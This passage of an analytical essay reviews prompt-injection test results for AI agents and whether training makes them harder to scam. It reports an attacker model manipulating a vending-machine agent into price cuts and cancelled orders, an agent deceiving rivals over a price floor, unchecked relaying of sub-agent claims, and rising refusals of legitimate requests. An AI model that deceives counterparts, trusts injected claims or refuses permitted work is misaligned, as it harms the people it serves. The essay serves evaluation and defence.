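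It's unclear what the 15-attempt figures measure. One scenario in 28 is 3.6%, so 2.0% can't be a simple count of scenarios broken. It could be the share of attacks that worked at least once in 15 tries, or an average over many random draws. The comparison between the two models holds either way, but the 2.0% isn't comparable to the scenario counts in Anthropic's older tests.

The browser results improved more. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 3.70% of attempts with reasoning on, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With reasoning off, the rate fell from 17.8% to 4.30%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments in Anthropic's own software. The headline overstates this result. Even if the environments were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129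 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Red-teamers also developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

A single benchmark can be misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but with safeguards off, browser attacks worked against it almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model, also did poorly at running a vending-machine business, so a record score on resisting injections evidently doesn't make a model a good buyer.

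Resistance seems to have improved again since then. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes prompt injection in its agentic tests, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the release, reports that robustness to indirect injections increased. The review also reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated alignment tests and slightly worse than Opus 5.

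Anthropic reports the browser gains of Opus 5 without naming a training change as the cause. The gains could come from new training against attacks, greater ability, or restored business training. This hardly matters to a user choosing a model, but another developer can't copy the improvement without knowing the cause.

### Would these methods stop a scam?

None of the training studies tested whether the model became more or less honest toward counterparts, or harder to cheat, though some came close to testing whether it became harder to cheat.

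After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a real vending-machine agent from Andon Labs in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Setting prices is part of a shopkeeper's job, so by the rule used for the supplier's email, at least the price cuts count as manipulation by a counterpart. But OpenAI used this to show the attacker's strength, and didn't report whether an agent running on GPT-5.6 would resist.

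GPT-5.6's training may help with some frauds. The Hacker News lists fraudulent payment instructions among the sample attacks, and these resemble the email that gives a supplier's "new" bank account. The training may not help with plain lies, like the one about the worthless membership.

*TRACER* includes attacks that rely on lies, such as giving the model a false answer presented as verified. Training on documents cut the success rate of these attacks from 54.5% to 3.4%, so a model can learn to doubt false claims while still using good evidence. But the model could check that answer by redoing the sum, whereas a buyer can't tell from a wholesaler's email whether the promised discount exists.

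Misinformation is also one of the six kinds of attack in *AgentSafeEvo*, but the published results don't separate it from the others. The rewards don't cover honesty toward third parties. If lying to a supplier helped the defender finish a task, and the judge didn't mark it unsafe, the training would reinforce the lie. Attack training doesn't rule out dishonesty, since GPT-5.6 Sol tricked its rivals over a price floor in the vending-machine games.

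Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 has a related gap. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment chapter, and Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass those agents' claims on to users without checking them. An agent that does this may also accept a wholesaler's claims unchecked. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to test settings where the model directs other agents.

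To make a model harder to cheat, a developer could apply the same ideas to trade. One model would play the sellers, some honest and some not, and would learn to extract money from the buyer. The buyer would earn rewards for good purchases and lose them for false statements and price agreements. RAISED's training tasks included legitimate guidance worded like an injection, which suggests that the market would also need honest offers that look suspicious, such as a real membership with real discounts. Without them, the buyer could learn to refuse everything unfamiliar.

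The developer can penalize only the lies that a grader detects, so it might also want the model to have its own reasons for honesty. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) discusses training on ethical reasoning, which gives a model examples of good conduct along with the reasons for it. Such training could suit Opus 4.8, which seemed to avoid misconduct partly because it expected punishment. If a model declines to invent a rival's quote because that would deceive the supplier, its reason still applies when nobody is checking.

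The self-reflection ablation gives this approach some indirect support, because examples of correct actions protected the model only when they came with explanations. But those explanations were about security, and the model didn't have to give up a profit to follow them.

Teaching an agent why lying is wrong doesn't help it recognise a liar. It might even make the agent more trusting, if the agent confuses treating suppliers considerately with believing them. Ethical training therefore seems better as a supplement to the hard market than as a replacement for it. An ablation could show how much each contributes.

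### What to retest

After any of these changes, a developer should run the following tests on the old and new versions. A careful user could run most of them at a smaller scale.

1. Test injections on every surface the agent uses, at the same reasoning setting, with safeguards off and then on. Small rates need many attempts. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% four times out of five takes about 1,140 independent attempts per version, spread over as many scenarios as possible.

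2. Include attacks adapted to each version, and replay them on both. The self-reflecting models show why, with rates near 1% on fixed attacks and 17% against an attacker trained on them.

3. Count false alarms and unfinished work. The harmless tasks should include some that require the agent to follow a tool's guidance, such as using a verification code. Include unrelated skills like programming, and requests that merely sound dangerous. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

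4. Test the whole system as people will use it. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers hand a conversation from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found the combination slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone. A shop owner who pays for the newer model could have the older, more gullible one answer a supplier.

5. Measure scam losses, prices paid and checks made, mostly in short exchanges with honest and dishonest sellers. About 290 dishonest offers per version would usually reveal a rise from 20% to 30% in the share it accepts. Add a few long runs for slower frauds.

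6. Record misconduct in those same runs, including invented quotes, price agreements, broken promises and withheld refunds. Run them with and without an instruction that forbids such behaviour. If scam losses fall while false statements rise, the developer has brought back the problem that led Anthropic to remove the training in the first place.
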